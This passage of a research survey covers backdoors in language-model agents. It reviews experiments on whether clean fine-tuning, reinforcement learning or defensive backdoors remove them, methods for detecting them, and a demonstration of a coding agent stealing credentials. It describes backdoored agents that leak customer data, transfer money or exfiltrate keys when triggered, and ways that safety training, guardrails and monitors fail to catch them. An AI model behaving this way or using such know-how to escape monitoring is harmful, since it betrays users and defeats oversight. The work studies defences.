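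Even a backdoor confined to a few neurons can stand out when an auditor has the original model for comparison, because it alters those neurons heavily, while legitimate fine-tuning alters many weights slightly. But the retailer may not have the original. If an insider edits the support model after fine-tuning but before release, only the vendor could have an unedited copy. Comparison is also harder for a compressed model from a public hub, because compression changes the file whether or not anyone has added a backdoor.

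## Experiments on whether further training removes a backdoor

The support vendor fine-tunes a base model that somebody else built, and the retailer may fine-tune the vendor's agent again on its own old tickets. Clean data in these later rounds could overwrite an earlier backdoor, but in most experiments on agents, clean data alone has left the backdoor working. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have long seen fine-tuning as a natural defence, but that the evidence for it is mixed.

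### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues published the best-known early result for language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt contained one year and deliberately vulnerable code when it contained the next. They then tried to remove the backdoor with three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model to respond to them properly. The backdoor could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

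Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to detect. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the result, it may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can only train the model on prompts that happen to cause bad outputs. The model may then stop misbehaving on those prompts but still respond to the real trigger, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

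Hubinger and colleagues studied models that wrote text and code but did not use tools. Later researchers repeated the test on agents, where an attack succeeds when the agent takes a harmful action. They also tried training aimed at triggers in general, which has worked much better than training on ordinary clean data.

### Agents after clean fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in three agent models and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same kind of task. They used half of the original data to plant the backdoor and a separate 30 per cent to clean the model. Attack success afterwards was between 90 and 100 per cent in all 12 combinations of model, task and cleaning method they tested. The success rate was unchanged in seven, slightly lower in three and slightly higher in two. The attack had altered only some of the model's layers, but retraining those layers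 made no clear difference.

Boisvert and colleagues ran a similar test on their customer-service and web agents. They fine-tuned a backdoored shop agent for airline work on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which 70 were about airlines and the rest showed general tool use. Attack success stayed above 90 per cent. They fine-tuned the web agent on the original recordings with every poisoned sample removed, and attack success stayed at 100 per cent. Task success rose at first in these experiments, so a company would have seen its fine-tuning working as intended. Training only an adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples also left attack success at 100 per cent.

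The backdoor could also carry over from one job to another. Before any cleaning, a heavily poisoned shop model with 7 billion weights leaked data in 98 per cent of airline tests with the trigger, although it had learned to leak only in shop tasks. A smaller, more lightly poisoned model leaked 47 per cent of the time in shop tasks but only 1 per cent in airline tasks. So if a company adapts a model to a new job and sees no leaks there, the backdoor might still work in the old job.

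Wen and colleagues found that one of their length-triggered backdoors, which made a model reveal its standing instructions, was less durable. They planted it in a code-writing model, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and the attack's success rate fell to about 40 per cent. The model classified 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for one that never had the backdoor, so its accuracy did not indicate a problem.

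Some of the news articles were probably long enough to activate the backdoor, so the clean data may have trained the model directly against it. The experiment also measured leaked text and involved no tool call, so it is a poor guide to the support agent.

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) also reports that clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor. The models in that study had learned to reproduce fixed passages of up to 10,000 characters. A passage that long may be easier to disrupt than a short tool call, because one wrong character can stop code from running.

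### Why rewarding completed tasks doesn't help

When Boisvert and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a poisoned shop agent, the agent completed more tasks but leaked as often as before. The training used 200 clean tasks and rewarded the agent for completing each one, regardless of how it did so.

Their method, group relative policy optimisation, compares several attempts at the same task. In its usual form, attempt *i* gets the score

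$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}
$$

where *rᵢ* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, *r̄* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so training had no leaks to discourage. Adding the trigger would not have helped much. Suppose the support agent attempts a ticket containing the trigger eight times, leaks the customer's record every time and resolves the ticket in four attempts. If the reward is 1 for resolving the ticket and 0 otherwise, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts score +1 and the others score −1. Training then encourages the leak in four attempts and discourages it equally in the other four, and the effects cancel out.

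The same is true if the agent leaks in only some attempts, as long as those attempts succeed as often as the others. The reward would penalise leaking only if it made the agent fail more often, for example by using up its allowed steps. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that this kind of training might even reinforce the malicious behaviour.

One proposed experiment would test rewards that judge each step. Such a reward could penalise an unnecessary request to an outside server, but only if the trigger appeared during training and the judge recognised the request as harmful.

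### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Huang and colleagues tested a defence for a company that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The company plants its own backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The trigger could be the user's location, network address, language or formal style of writing. When the trigger appeared, the agent might delete a file, email an outsider or transfer money. Before the defence began, the backdoors usually had an attack success rate close to 100 per cent and a false trigger rate close to zero.

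The defensive backdoor always had a different trigger and a different action from the original, since a real defender would know neither. Its action came from the same list of harmful actions, although a company would presumably choose something harmless. The researchers also trained the agent to write a fixed phrase whenever it detected a trigger, to measure recognition separately from the harmful action. A real attacker would have no reason to include this phrase, and it may have affected the results.

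Planting the defensive backdoor had four possible effects on the original one:

| Outcome | Runs | Effect of the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original attack had almost disappeared |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still recognised the trigger but stopped performing the original action, and sometimes performed the defensive backdoor's action |
| Partly preserved | 10 | The original attack was weaker but still present |
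| Persistent | 15 | The original attack still worked at least half the time |

These figures cover the 100 runs in which the defensive backdoor took hold, so each count is also a percentage. The defensive backdoor failed to take hold in another 15 runs, so the first step produced 56 confirmed erasures in 115 attempts, or 49 per cent. A defender could detect that the defensive backdoor had not taken hold by testing its known trigger, and then try again.

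The original attack stopped or nearly stopped in 75 of the 100 runs, counting both the erased and the rerouted cases. But in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger caused the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. The researchers also found this behaviour in some cases they had counted as erased. If that action were harmless, such as writing a line in a log, it would pose little risk to the retailer.

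The original attack never persisted when the second backdoor's trigger was of the same type as the first, such as when both were languages. Huang and colleagues think the second backdoor overwrites a shared link between recognising that type of trigger and acting on it. In these experiments, triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase, so the pattern might be weaker for a backdoor without one.

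#### Unlearning the defensive backdoor

The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on examples in which the defensive trigger appeared and the agent behaved properly. In one version, the agent simply carried on with the user's task. In the other, it acknowledged the trigger and declined the harmful action before continuing.

The original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second. Huang and colleagues report that this step erased almost all the backdoors that had survived the first step. However, the 40 detailed results come mostly from cases where the original backdoor had not fully persisted, so 21 out of 22 is not the chance of removing a backdoor that still works well.

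In a check of three agents trained to decline, all three still detected the defensive trigger every time but no longer performed its action. Training can therefore stop an agent from acting on a trigger without removing its ability to detect it.

#### Models with several backdoors

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor in case the company removes the first. Huang and colleagues built models with two to four backdoors each and then added a defensive one. This erased the original backdoors in 28 of 78 cases (36 per cent), compared with 56 per cent when the model had only one original backdoor. In most of the additional failures, the original backdoors were rerouted or weakened rather than fully intact. Unlearning the defensive backdoor then removed the originals in 19 of 21 cases.

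The researchers also tested a defender who knows one of the original triggers, as a company might after investigating a leak. Training directly against that trigger always removed its backdoor, and it removed the others in 52 of 60 cases. In one exception, the training removed a backdoor triggered by the user's network address, but a second one, which transferred money when the user wrote in French, still worked every time. A company that finds and removes one backdoor can't assume that the model has no others.

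#### Traces inside the model

Huang and colleagues examined some models with the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates which words a model's internal state favours at each layer. In a cleaned model, the final layers favoured a normal reply even when the original trigger was present, but words associated with the trigger still ranked in the top ten at some intermediate layers.

These traces are a reason to test the model again after any later fine-tuning, in case new training strengthens them. They don't prove that the backdoor could return, because before cleaning, the model had similar traces when it read an ordinary network address and still behaved normally.

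### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments on agents differ in how heavily the researchers poisoned the starting model and in what they did to clean it.

| Experiment | Poisoned data used for the starting model | Further training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Half of the training data | Clean examples of the same tasks | 90–100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, airline | Half as many poisoned traces as clean ones | Clean examples, mostly of general tool use | Over 90% |
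| Boisvert and colleagues, web | A quarter as many poisoned samples as clean ones | The original data without the poison | 100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop | 5% as many poisoned traces as clean ones | Rewards for completed tasks | 99.6–99.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Equal numbers of poisoned and clean traces | Planting a defensive backdoor | 5% or less in 75 of 100 runs |

The type of data probably explains much of the difference. Let *L*꜀ be the loss on the clean examples and *L*ᵦ the loss on examples where the trigger appears and the agent performs the attacker's action. *L*ᵦ is low when the backdoor works well, so a defender wants it to rise. One small step of simple training on the clean examples changes it by about

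$$
\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c
$$

Here *η* is the size of the step, and each gradient (∇) is the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. The backdoor weakens if the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, because their product is then negative. If the gradients are unrelated, as one would expect when the clean tickets never contain the trigger, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

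Another reason a reliable backdoor may survive light fine-tuning is that its loss is already near its minimum. The gradient there is almost zero, so the weights have to move some distance before the backdoor becomes noticeably weaker, and light fine-tuning may never move them that far.

To unlearn a known trigger, the model is trained on different examples, in which the agent encounters an odd cue and carries on with its work. If the model handles the known and unknown triggers in partly the same way, training it to ignore one should also weaken its response to the other. This would explain the side effect that Huang and colleagues observed, though their experiments don't show that it is the cause.

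The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also differed. In the airline experiment, Boisvert and colleagues did the further training at a tenth of the rate they had used to plant the backdoor. Huang and colleagues generally kept the same rate throughout. The lower rate may therefore explain part of the airline result, but probably not the web result, because Boisvert and colleagues give a single range of learning rates for all their web experiments.

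Heavy poisoning might make a backdoor more durable, but it doesn't explain the conflict either. The models that Huang and colleagues cleaned had also learned from a large share of poisoned traces, and the lightly poisoned shop agent kept its backdoor through reinforcement learning. The content of the traces may matter more than their number. Huang and colleagues took five of their most persistent backdoors and rebuilt each with traces from a different teacher model. The rebuilt backdoors worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. Five cases are too few to show what makes some traces produce a more durable backdoor.

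Huang and colleagues did not also give the same poisoned models an equal amount of ordinary clean training, so it isn't possible to say how many of the 56 erasures were due to the defensive backdoor and how many would have happened with any fine-tuning of similar strength.

### Larger models, prepared attackers and lost ability

The agents in these experiments had at most 13 billion weights, and Huang and colleagues tested their defence on only one model and one set of simulated tools. Because Hubinger and colleagues found the most persistent backdoors in their largest models, a method that works on a small agent might work less well on a large one.

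Huang and colleagues also did not design the original backdoors to withstand cleaning. A malicious provider could apply the defence to its own models before release and publish one whose backdoor survived. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes backdoors built to persist through further training, and reports tests with a round of clean training on the original task followed by training on programming and mathematics. According to Huang and colleagues, the method aligns the gradient of the poisoned examples with that of the clean task. This makes the product in the formula above positive, so clean training would strengthen the backdoor.

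Some backdoors are designed to activate only after the buyer customises the model. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes such backdoors for language models. Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrated them in image classifiers in *Dormant Backdoor*, where the attack success rate rose from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on clean data can also activate a backdoor that wasn't designed to respond to it. *All-in-One* (2026) reports fine-tuning a compromised 8-billion-parameter model on two ordinary datasets. On programming examples, the backdoor's success rate reached 14 per cent and then fell to zero. On general text, it reached 93 per cent within 100 training steps and was still high after 1,500. A company would have had no obvious way to tell in advance which dataset would leave the backdoor active.

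Cleaning may also make an agent less useful. Huang and colleagues found that task success fell by an average of 4 percentage points in the version where the agent carried on with the user's task. For a retailer with 2,000 tickets a day, that would mean about 80 more unresolved tickets daily. Some training runs did far more damage. With two combinations of trigger and action, the agent completed at most 4 per cent of its ordinary tasks after training at the usual learning rate, even though the backdoor had installed normally.

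Clean data can cause similar damage if it is too narrow. One model trained only on clean traces completed none of its 26 everyday tasks, because it never finished its reasoning and so never made a valid tool call. The researchers attributed this to the small variety of tasks in the training data. A retailer that fine-tunes an agent on a few kinds of old ticket could have the same problem, so it would need to repeat its ordinary trial after cleaning the model. That trial should be larger than the researchers' tests, which had only 16 to 40 distinct tasks in each area and could easily miss a small loss of ability in a single model.

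## Experiments on detecting a backdoor

Further training often fails to remove a backdoor, so a company would want to check a model for one before relying on it. The detection methods it can use depend on its access to the model and the training data. A vendor preparing to fine-tune a model has the training traces. A retailer that downloads the finished agent has the weights, and perhaps also the original model it was fine-tuned from. A retailer that uses the agent over the internet can only observe its behavior.

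A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. A detector that flagged items at random would have equal rates, so a detector is useful only if its true positive rate is well above its false positive rate.

### Screening the training traces

A vendor could try to remove poisoned traces before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with four off-the-shelf guardrail models, which are language models that label text or actions as safe or unsafe. The guardrails did badly on traces that the researchers had poisoned directly.

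| Guardrail model | Web: poisoned samples flagged | Web: clean samples flagged | Shop: poisoned traces flagged | Shop: clean traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

AprielGuard flagged poisoned web samples about five times as often as clean ones, but it missed 97 per cent of the poisoned samples. From shop data with 4,000 clean traces and 100 poisoned ones, it would remove about 250 clean traces and four poisoned ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged more than half of the clean shop traces because customer-service work involves addresses and payment cards, which it flagged whether or not anything was wrong.

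Boisvert and colleagues think these tools fail because they examine inputs and outputs in isolation. Suppose a trace shows the support agent sending a customer's name and address to an outside server. The call is legitimate if the customer asked to rearrange a delivery and the server belongs to the courier, but it is a leak if nobody made such a request. A guardrail can distinguish these cases only if it uses the customer's request, the earlier steps and the retailer's rules. The poisoned traces also continue with the customer's task after the leak, so the end of the trace looks normal.

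With environment poisoning, each poisoned trace contains a written hostile instruction, which should make the trace easier to detect. AprielGuard flagged 69.3 per cent of the poisoned traces in the web data, with no false positives. In the shop data, it flagged only 9.7 per cent of them, along with 6.5 per cent of clean traces. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard flagged no poisoned traces. Boisvert and colleagues think the hostile instruction manipulated these two guardrails as well as the teacher.

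Even AprielGuard's result on the web data would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples. That is more than the 225 that first had any effect in the direct-poisoning experiment, but fewer than the 454 that made the backdoor reliable. A filter only needs to bring the number of poisoned samples below the point where the model learns the backdoor. If that point were also 225 here, catching about 82 per cent would be enough, but the two experiments used different triggers, so it could well be different.

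### Searching the weights for a trigger

A retailer that downloads a finished model usually has no traces to screen. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for this situation. It needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, and works in four steps.

1. *Draw out memorised text.* The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. In tests on one model family, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones.
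2. *Find recurring fragments.* The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It then takes the fragments from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. *Score the fragments.* The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model responds, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
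4. *Test the candidates.* The scanner puts each candidate in front of a larger set of ordinary prompts and checks whether it changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present:

$$
\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a\,A_i(x)+b\,E_i(x)+c\,D_i(x)\big)
$$

Here *x* is the candidate and *n* is the number of ordinary prompts. *A*ᵢ, *E*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ measure the three signs on prompt *i*, and *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each sign counts. A candidate with a lower score is more suspicious.

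*A* measures attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. When the backdoored models processed a user's question, they drew very little on the trigger's tokens, as if they handled the trigger separately.

*E* is mainly the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible next words. If the model splits the probability equally among eight words, the entropy is 3 bits, and if it puts all the probability on one word, the entropy is zero. A trigger that forces one answer sharply lowers the entropy.

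*D* measures divergence from normal behaviour. The scanner records the model's usual answer to a prompt, then calculates how probable that answer is when the candidate trigger comes before the prompt. A real trigger makes the usual answer very unlikely.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. This makes a learned backdoor easier to find than one that checks a cryptographic signature, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, where an almost correct signature doesn't activate the backdoor.

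#### Results of the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence. In the other six, it made the model write insecure code.

| Effect of the trigger | Model family | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion weights) | 6 | 4 |
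| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors (88 per cent) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. In three of the six misses, the third step ranked pieces of the attacker's sentence above the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step.

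None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold in the fixed-sentence test, although one came close. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

The researchers also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. On three of the model families, BAIT detected 43 to 92 per cent of the backdoors, compared with 67 to 100 per cent for the new scanner. ICLScan detected at most 42 per cent, even when the researchers gave it an exact description of what the backdoor did. Both earlier detectors did worse than their developers had claimed, so the new scanner's results should probably be treated as provisional until someone else tests it.

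#### What the scanner could miss

Microsoft says the scanner can't examine a model that customers reach only through an API, works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

The support agent would be a harder case than most of the models in the table. Its output during a leak is a tool call rather than text or code, and it varies because each leak contains a different customer's record. The fourth step would need a new version that checks whether a candidate makes the agent send out data. This seems feasible, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could design such tests. But their own tests and values of *a* and *b* differed between the two kinds of backdoor, so a company that didn't know which kind to expect would have to try several versions.

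The scanner also searches for trigger text, and backdoors that respond to the length of a conversation, like those built by Wen and colleagues, have none. If an attacker edited the model's finished weights directly, there is also no obvious reason why the model would reproduce poisoned examples.

The share of poisoned data may also matter. In the fixed-sentence experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. The shop agents built by Boisvert and colleagues learned their backdoor from far smaller shares of poisoned traces. A model might memorise those traces less thoroughly, which would make the first step less effective.

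### Searching the weights for edited neurons

Zeng and colleagues tried to detect the few neurons rewritten by Lazarus, their own method of editing a finished model. They used 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones that were publicly available. The detectors received each model without its original for comparison.

In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 acted as auditors. Each auditor had up to two hours with each model it audited, and could inspect the model's weights and run it. The auditors received no information about the attack and had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined" for each model.

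| Auditor | Actual state of the model | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors rarely accused an unedited model, so an accusation from either would justify a closer look. They were less useful for clearing models, because Astra never called any model clean and Opus called 47 of the 114 edited models clean. A retailer that relied on Opus's approval could easily install a model with a backdoor.

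In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5, the auditor found all seven edited neurons in one model. The result was less impressive than it looked, because an example in the auditor's instructions happened to name one of those neurons, and another session with the same instructions wrongly flagged the unedited version of the model.

Zeng and colleagues also built a conventional statistical detector. It takes five measurements of the last layer of neurons, such as whether one neuron's weights are unusually large, and combines them into a probability that somebody has edited the model. After fitting it to 151 of the models, they tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 per cent) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7 per cent). Because the test included only 31 unedited models, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 25 per cent.

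These edits are visible because a few neurons have to overpower the rest of the model. Each neuron has two lists of weights that determine when it activates, *g* and *u*, and one that determines its effect on the output, *d*. For an edit that uses exactly one neuron per token of the command, Zeng and colleagues proved that every edited neuron must satisfy

$$
\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sum_{p=1}^{P}\lVert h_p\rVert^4}}
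$$

The bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers. *P* is the number of tokens in the command, *h*ₚ is the model's internal state at token *p*, and *γ* measures how strongly and independently the neurons push the model towards those tokens. A strong enough push therefore requires unusually large weights, and an inspector can look for these without knowing the trigger or the command.

The proof doesn't give a detection rate, and the statistical detector uses a somewhat different measurement from the one in the proof. All 114 edited models were variants of the same three originals, and variants of these originals appeared in both the data used to fit the detector and the test data. The 91.4 per cent result shows that the detector can recognise more edits of the kind it was fitted on, but other ways of editing weights may leave different signs.

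In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, points out that Microsoft's article recommends AI auditors without giving operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs. The underlying paper does give error rates, but they come from a laboratory collection in which more than half of the models had been edited. They don't measure how auditors would perform on the models a company considers buying, or what an audit would cost. Kirkwood adds that detecting experimental edits doesn't prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who had planned for it.

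### Comparing the weights with the original

An inspector who has the original model can subtract its weights from those of the new one. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told the publication that reliable detection requires this comparison. But the Lazarus detection experiments didn't use the original model, so their error rates don't show how much the comparison would help.

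The comparison should work well when a small edit is the only change to the model. With a Lazarus edit, subtracting the original weights would give exactly zero for every neuron except the few rewritten ones. The inspector would then know which neurons to examine and would have no innocent explanation for the change.

A fine-tuned model is much harder to judge. Suppose a vendor has trained the support agent on a mixture of clean and poisoned traces. To a rough approximation, the difference from the original is

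$$
\Delta W=\Delta W_{\text{task}}+\Delta W_{\text{backdoor}}
$$

where Δ*W*_task is the change that makes the agent better at support work and Δ*W*_backdoor is the change that makes it leak. The inspector can calculate the total, but not the two parts. Both consist of small changes spread over many of the same weights, and both come from the same training run. To separate them, the inspector would need to know what an honest version of the training would have produced, and only the vendor has the traces needed to find out.

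A retailer could ask the vendor which model it started from, then check that the changes are broad and moderate, as expected from fine-tuning. This could expose an insider who rewrote a few neurons afterwards, but not poisoned traces. The check is therefore best suited to models that are supposed to be unmodified copies, whereas the retailer is paying its vendor for a modified one.

### Watching the agent at work

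Some detectors monitor a running agent to catch the backdoor when it activates. Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrail models, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, which inspected what the agents read and did. For agents trained on the traces from environment poisoning, the attack success rate on shop tasks stayed at 100 per cent with either guardrail. On web tasks it was about 92 per cent without a guardrail, 85 per cent with LlamaFirewall and 93 per cent with Granite Guardian.

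#### Watch the Weights

Boisvert and colleagues also tested Watch the Weights, a method Zhong and Raghunathan published in 2025. It uses singular value decomposition to summarise the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights as a few main directions of change. While the agent works, the method measures how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions. It flags any task where this measurement falls outside the range seen on clean examples.

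The idea is sensible because a backdoor learned in fine-tuning should use some of the changes that fine-tuning made. In the experiments, the method flagged every task with the trigger, but it also flagged 97 per cent of normal airline tasks and all normal web tasks.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the failure on the clean examples used to set the normal range. In the airline test, these came from the data they had used for further fine-tuning, which was mostly not about airlines, so ordinary airline tasks looked unusual by comparison. For the web test, they used 10,000 recordings from another dataset collected on the same websites, but this didn't work either.

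A retailer might get better results by setting the range with its own past tickets. It would need enough tickets to cover unusual but legitimate requests, and it would have to be sure that none contained the trigger, because if any did, the method would count the backdoor's activity as normal. It would also need the original weights and access to the model's internal activity, which a customer of a hosted agent doesn't have.

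#### Patterns of behaviour

Defenders can also monitor an agent from outside, using only a record of its actions. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 such records, half normal and half showing an attack, from agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Sanna then trained a classifier to recognise the attacks from 51 measurements of each record, such as how long the steps took, which tools followed one another and how much data went in and out.

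The classifier's accuracy averaged 92.7 per cent when the training and test records came from the same model, but fell to 49.2 per cent, about the same as chance, when they came from different models. Signs of an attack on one model were evidently of little use for detecting an attack on another. The timing measurements varied especially widely, though Sanna notes that this may partly reflect the speed of each provider's servers.

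Training the classifier on records from all six models and identifying the model that produced each one raised accuracy to 90.6 per cent. Most of this improvement seems to come from the wider training data, because a classifier trained on all six models without this information reached 89.8 per cent. Both classifiers were trained on attacks on every model they were tested on, so the 49.2 per cent is probably more relevant to a retailer with a new agent and no examples of it misbehaving.

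None of the attacks involved a backdoor in the weights. Sanna simulated poisoned training by putting malicious examples into the agents' instructions, and simulated tampered tools by replacing normal ones. Many of the attacks were also conspicuous. In the simulated poisoning, agents averaged about 12 file reads, compared with two in normal runs. The credential theft built by Pallakonda and colleagues added only one command, which might be much harder to detect this way.

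### False alarms when triggers are rare

A false positive rate that looks tolerable in a balanced test can make a detector useless in practice, because most of a company's tasks never contain a trigger. Let *π* be the share of tasks with the trigger, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then

$$
\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}
$$

Suppose the support agent handles 10,000 tasks and 10 of them contain the trigger. At the rates Watch the Weights reports for airline tasks, the retailer would get an alarm for all 10 and for 97 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 9,700 alarms in total. Only about one in 970 would be real. If staff checked only the tasks that raised an alarm, they would still have to read all but about 300 of the 10,000.

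Sanna works through a similar example with 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks. The best classifier would miss about seven attacks and raise about 703 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real. With only 10 attacks, about one alarm in 77 would be real. Even a detector that caught all 10 would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be real. None of the monitoring methods in these experiments came close to that rate while catching most of the attacks.

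False alarms are less of a problem for a company that scans models before buying one. If the retailer ran the statistical detector for Lazarus on five clean candidates, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, which might take up some expert time or lead it to reject a good model. The problem is much bigger for a public hub. If it scanned 100,000 uploads, of which 10 had been edited, it would have to investigate about 9,700 false alarms to find nine of the edited models.

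### Backdoors built for the test

All of these detection rates were measured on backdoors or attacks that researchers created. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their 47 backdoored models themselves, and the names of the other two, from Hugging Face, openly described them as backdoored. Zeng and colleagues looked for their own edits, and Sanna looked for simulated attacks. Researchers have little choice, since they need to know which models have a backdoor to count the misses. But a real attacker could choose a different trigger, action or method, and might have tested the backdoor against the published detectors first.

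False positive rates are easier to establish, because researchers can run a detector on large numbers of models that companies use, if they assume that nearly all of those models are clean. Testing each detector on backdoors built by another team would also be harder and fairer. Boisvert and colleagues mention the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues as a starting point for detectors designed for agents, and the shop agents that Boisvert's team poisoned would be an obvious place to start such tests.

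Until then, a clean scan is hard to interpret. Suppose a scanner that never raises false alarms examines 1,000 fine-tuned agents, chosen at random from those on sale, and flags none. If it catches 88 per cent of real backdoors, a buyer could be fairly confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 agents on sale contain a backdoor. If it catches only 5 per cent, the figure could be as high as 60 in 1,000.

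## Demonstrations on working products and the record of real incidents

Security companies and independent developers have also built backdoored models, and some have run them in software that programmers use every day. They usually measure less than academic researchers do, but a few of their tests use setups closer to what a company would install. Outside these demonstrations, attackers have repeatedly spread malware through AI products, but there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker hiding a backdoor in a model's weights and using it against a company.

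### Credential theft through a real coding agent

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery published the demonstration that most resembles a real attack. According to slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the company fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using a public dataset of tool-use conversations, and ran it through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The model worked normally until a trigger phrase appeared. It then made a tool call that downloaded a program, which uploaded credentials and private login keys from the agent's working folder. The demonstration cost less than $50.

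This demonstration mainly adds a commercial harness to the laboratory work. Most of the fine-tuning experiments used simulated tools, and many of the calls from the Qwen model edited with Lazarus were malformed. A small backdoored model could still produce a call that Codex CLI, a finished product from another company, ran.

The backdoor was also hard to remove. slabb reports that the researchers trained about 43 million extra weights, equal to 0.6 per cent of the model, and that the ones in the later layers mattered most. Setting those to zero reduced the attack success rate only from 100 to 77 per cent, so a defender who correctly identified and removed them would still have a model that usually stole the credentials.

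ProjectDiscovery warns about "abliterated" models, which are altered to stop refusing requests. Security testers have a legitimate reason to want one, because an ordinary model may refuse to help them attack their own systems. They often have to download it from a stranger, and they expect its weights to differ from the original's, so a difference wouldn't look suspicious.

ProjectDiscovery's demonstration had no real victim. The researchers chose the harness, supplied the trigger and put nothing between the model and Codex to inspect the calls. A company that required approval for new commands, or blocked connections to unknown servers, might have stopped the theft. ProjectDiscovery published the work on its own website, not in a peer-reviewed journal. The claim that the model otherwise behaved normally is weaker evidence than a false trigger rate measured over a known number of requests.

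### Insecure code for under $100

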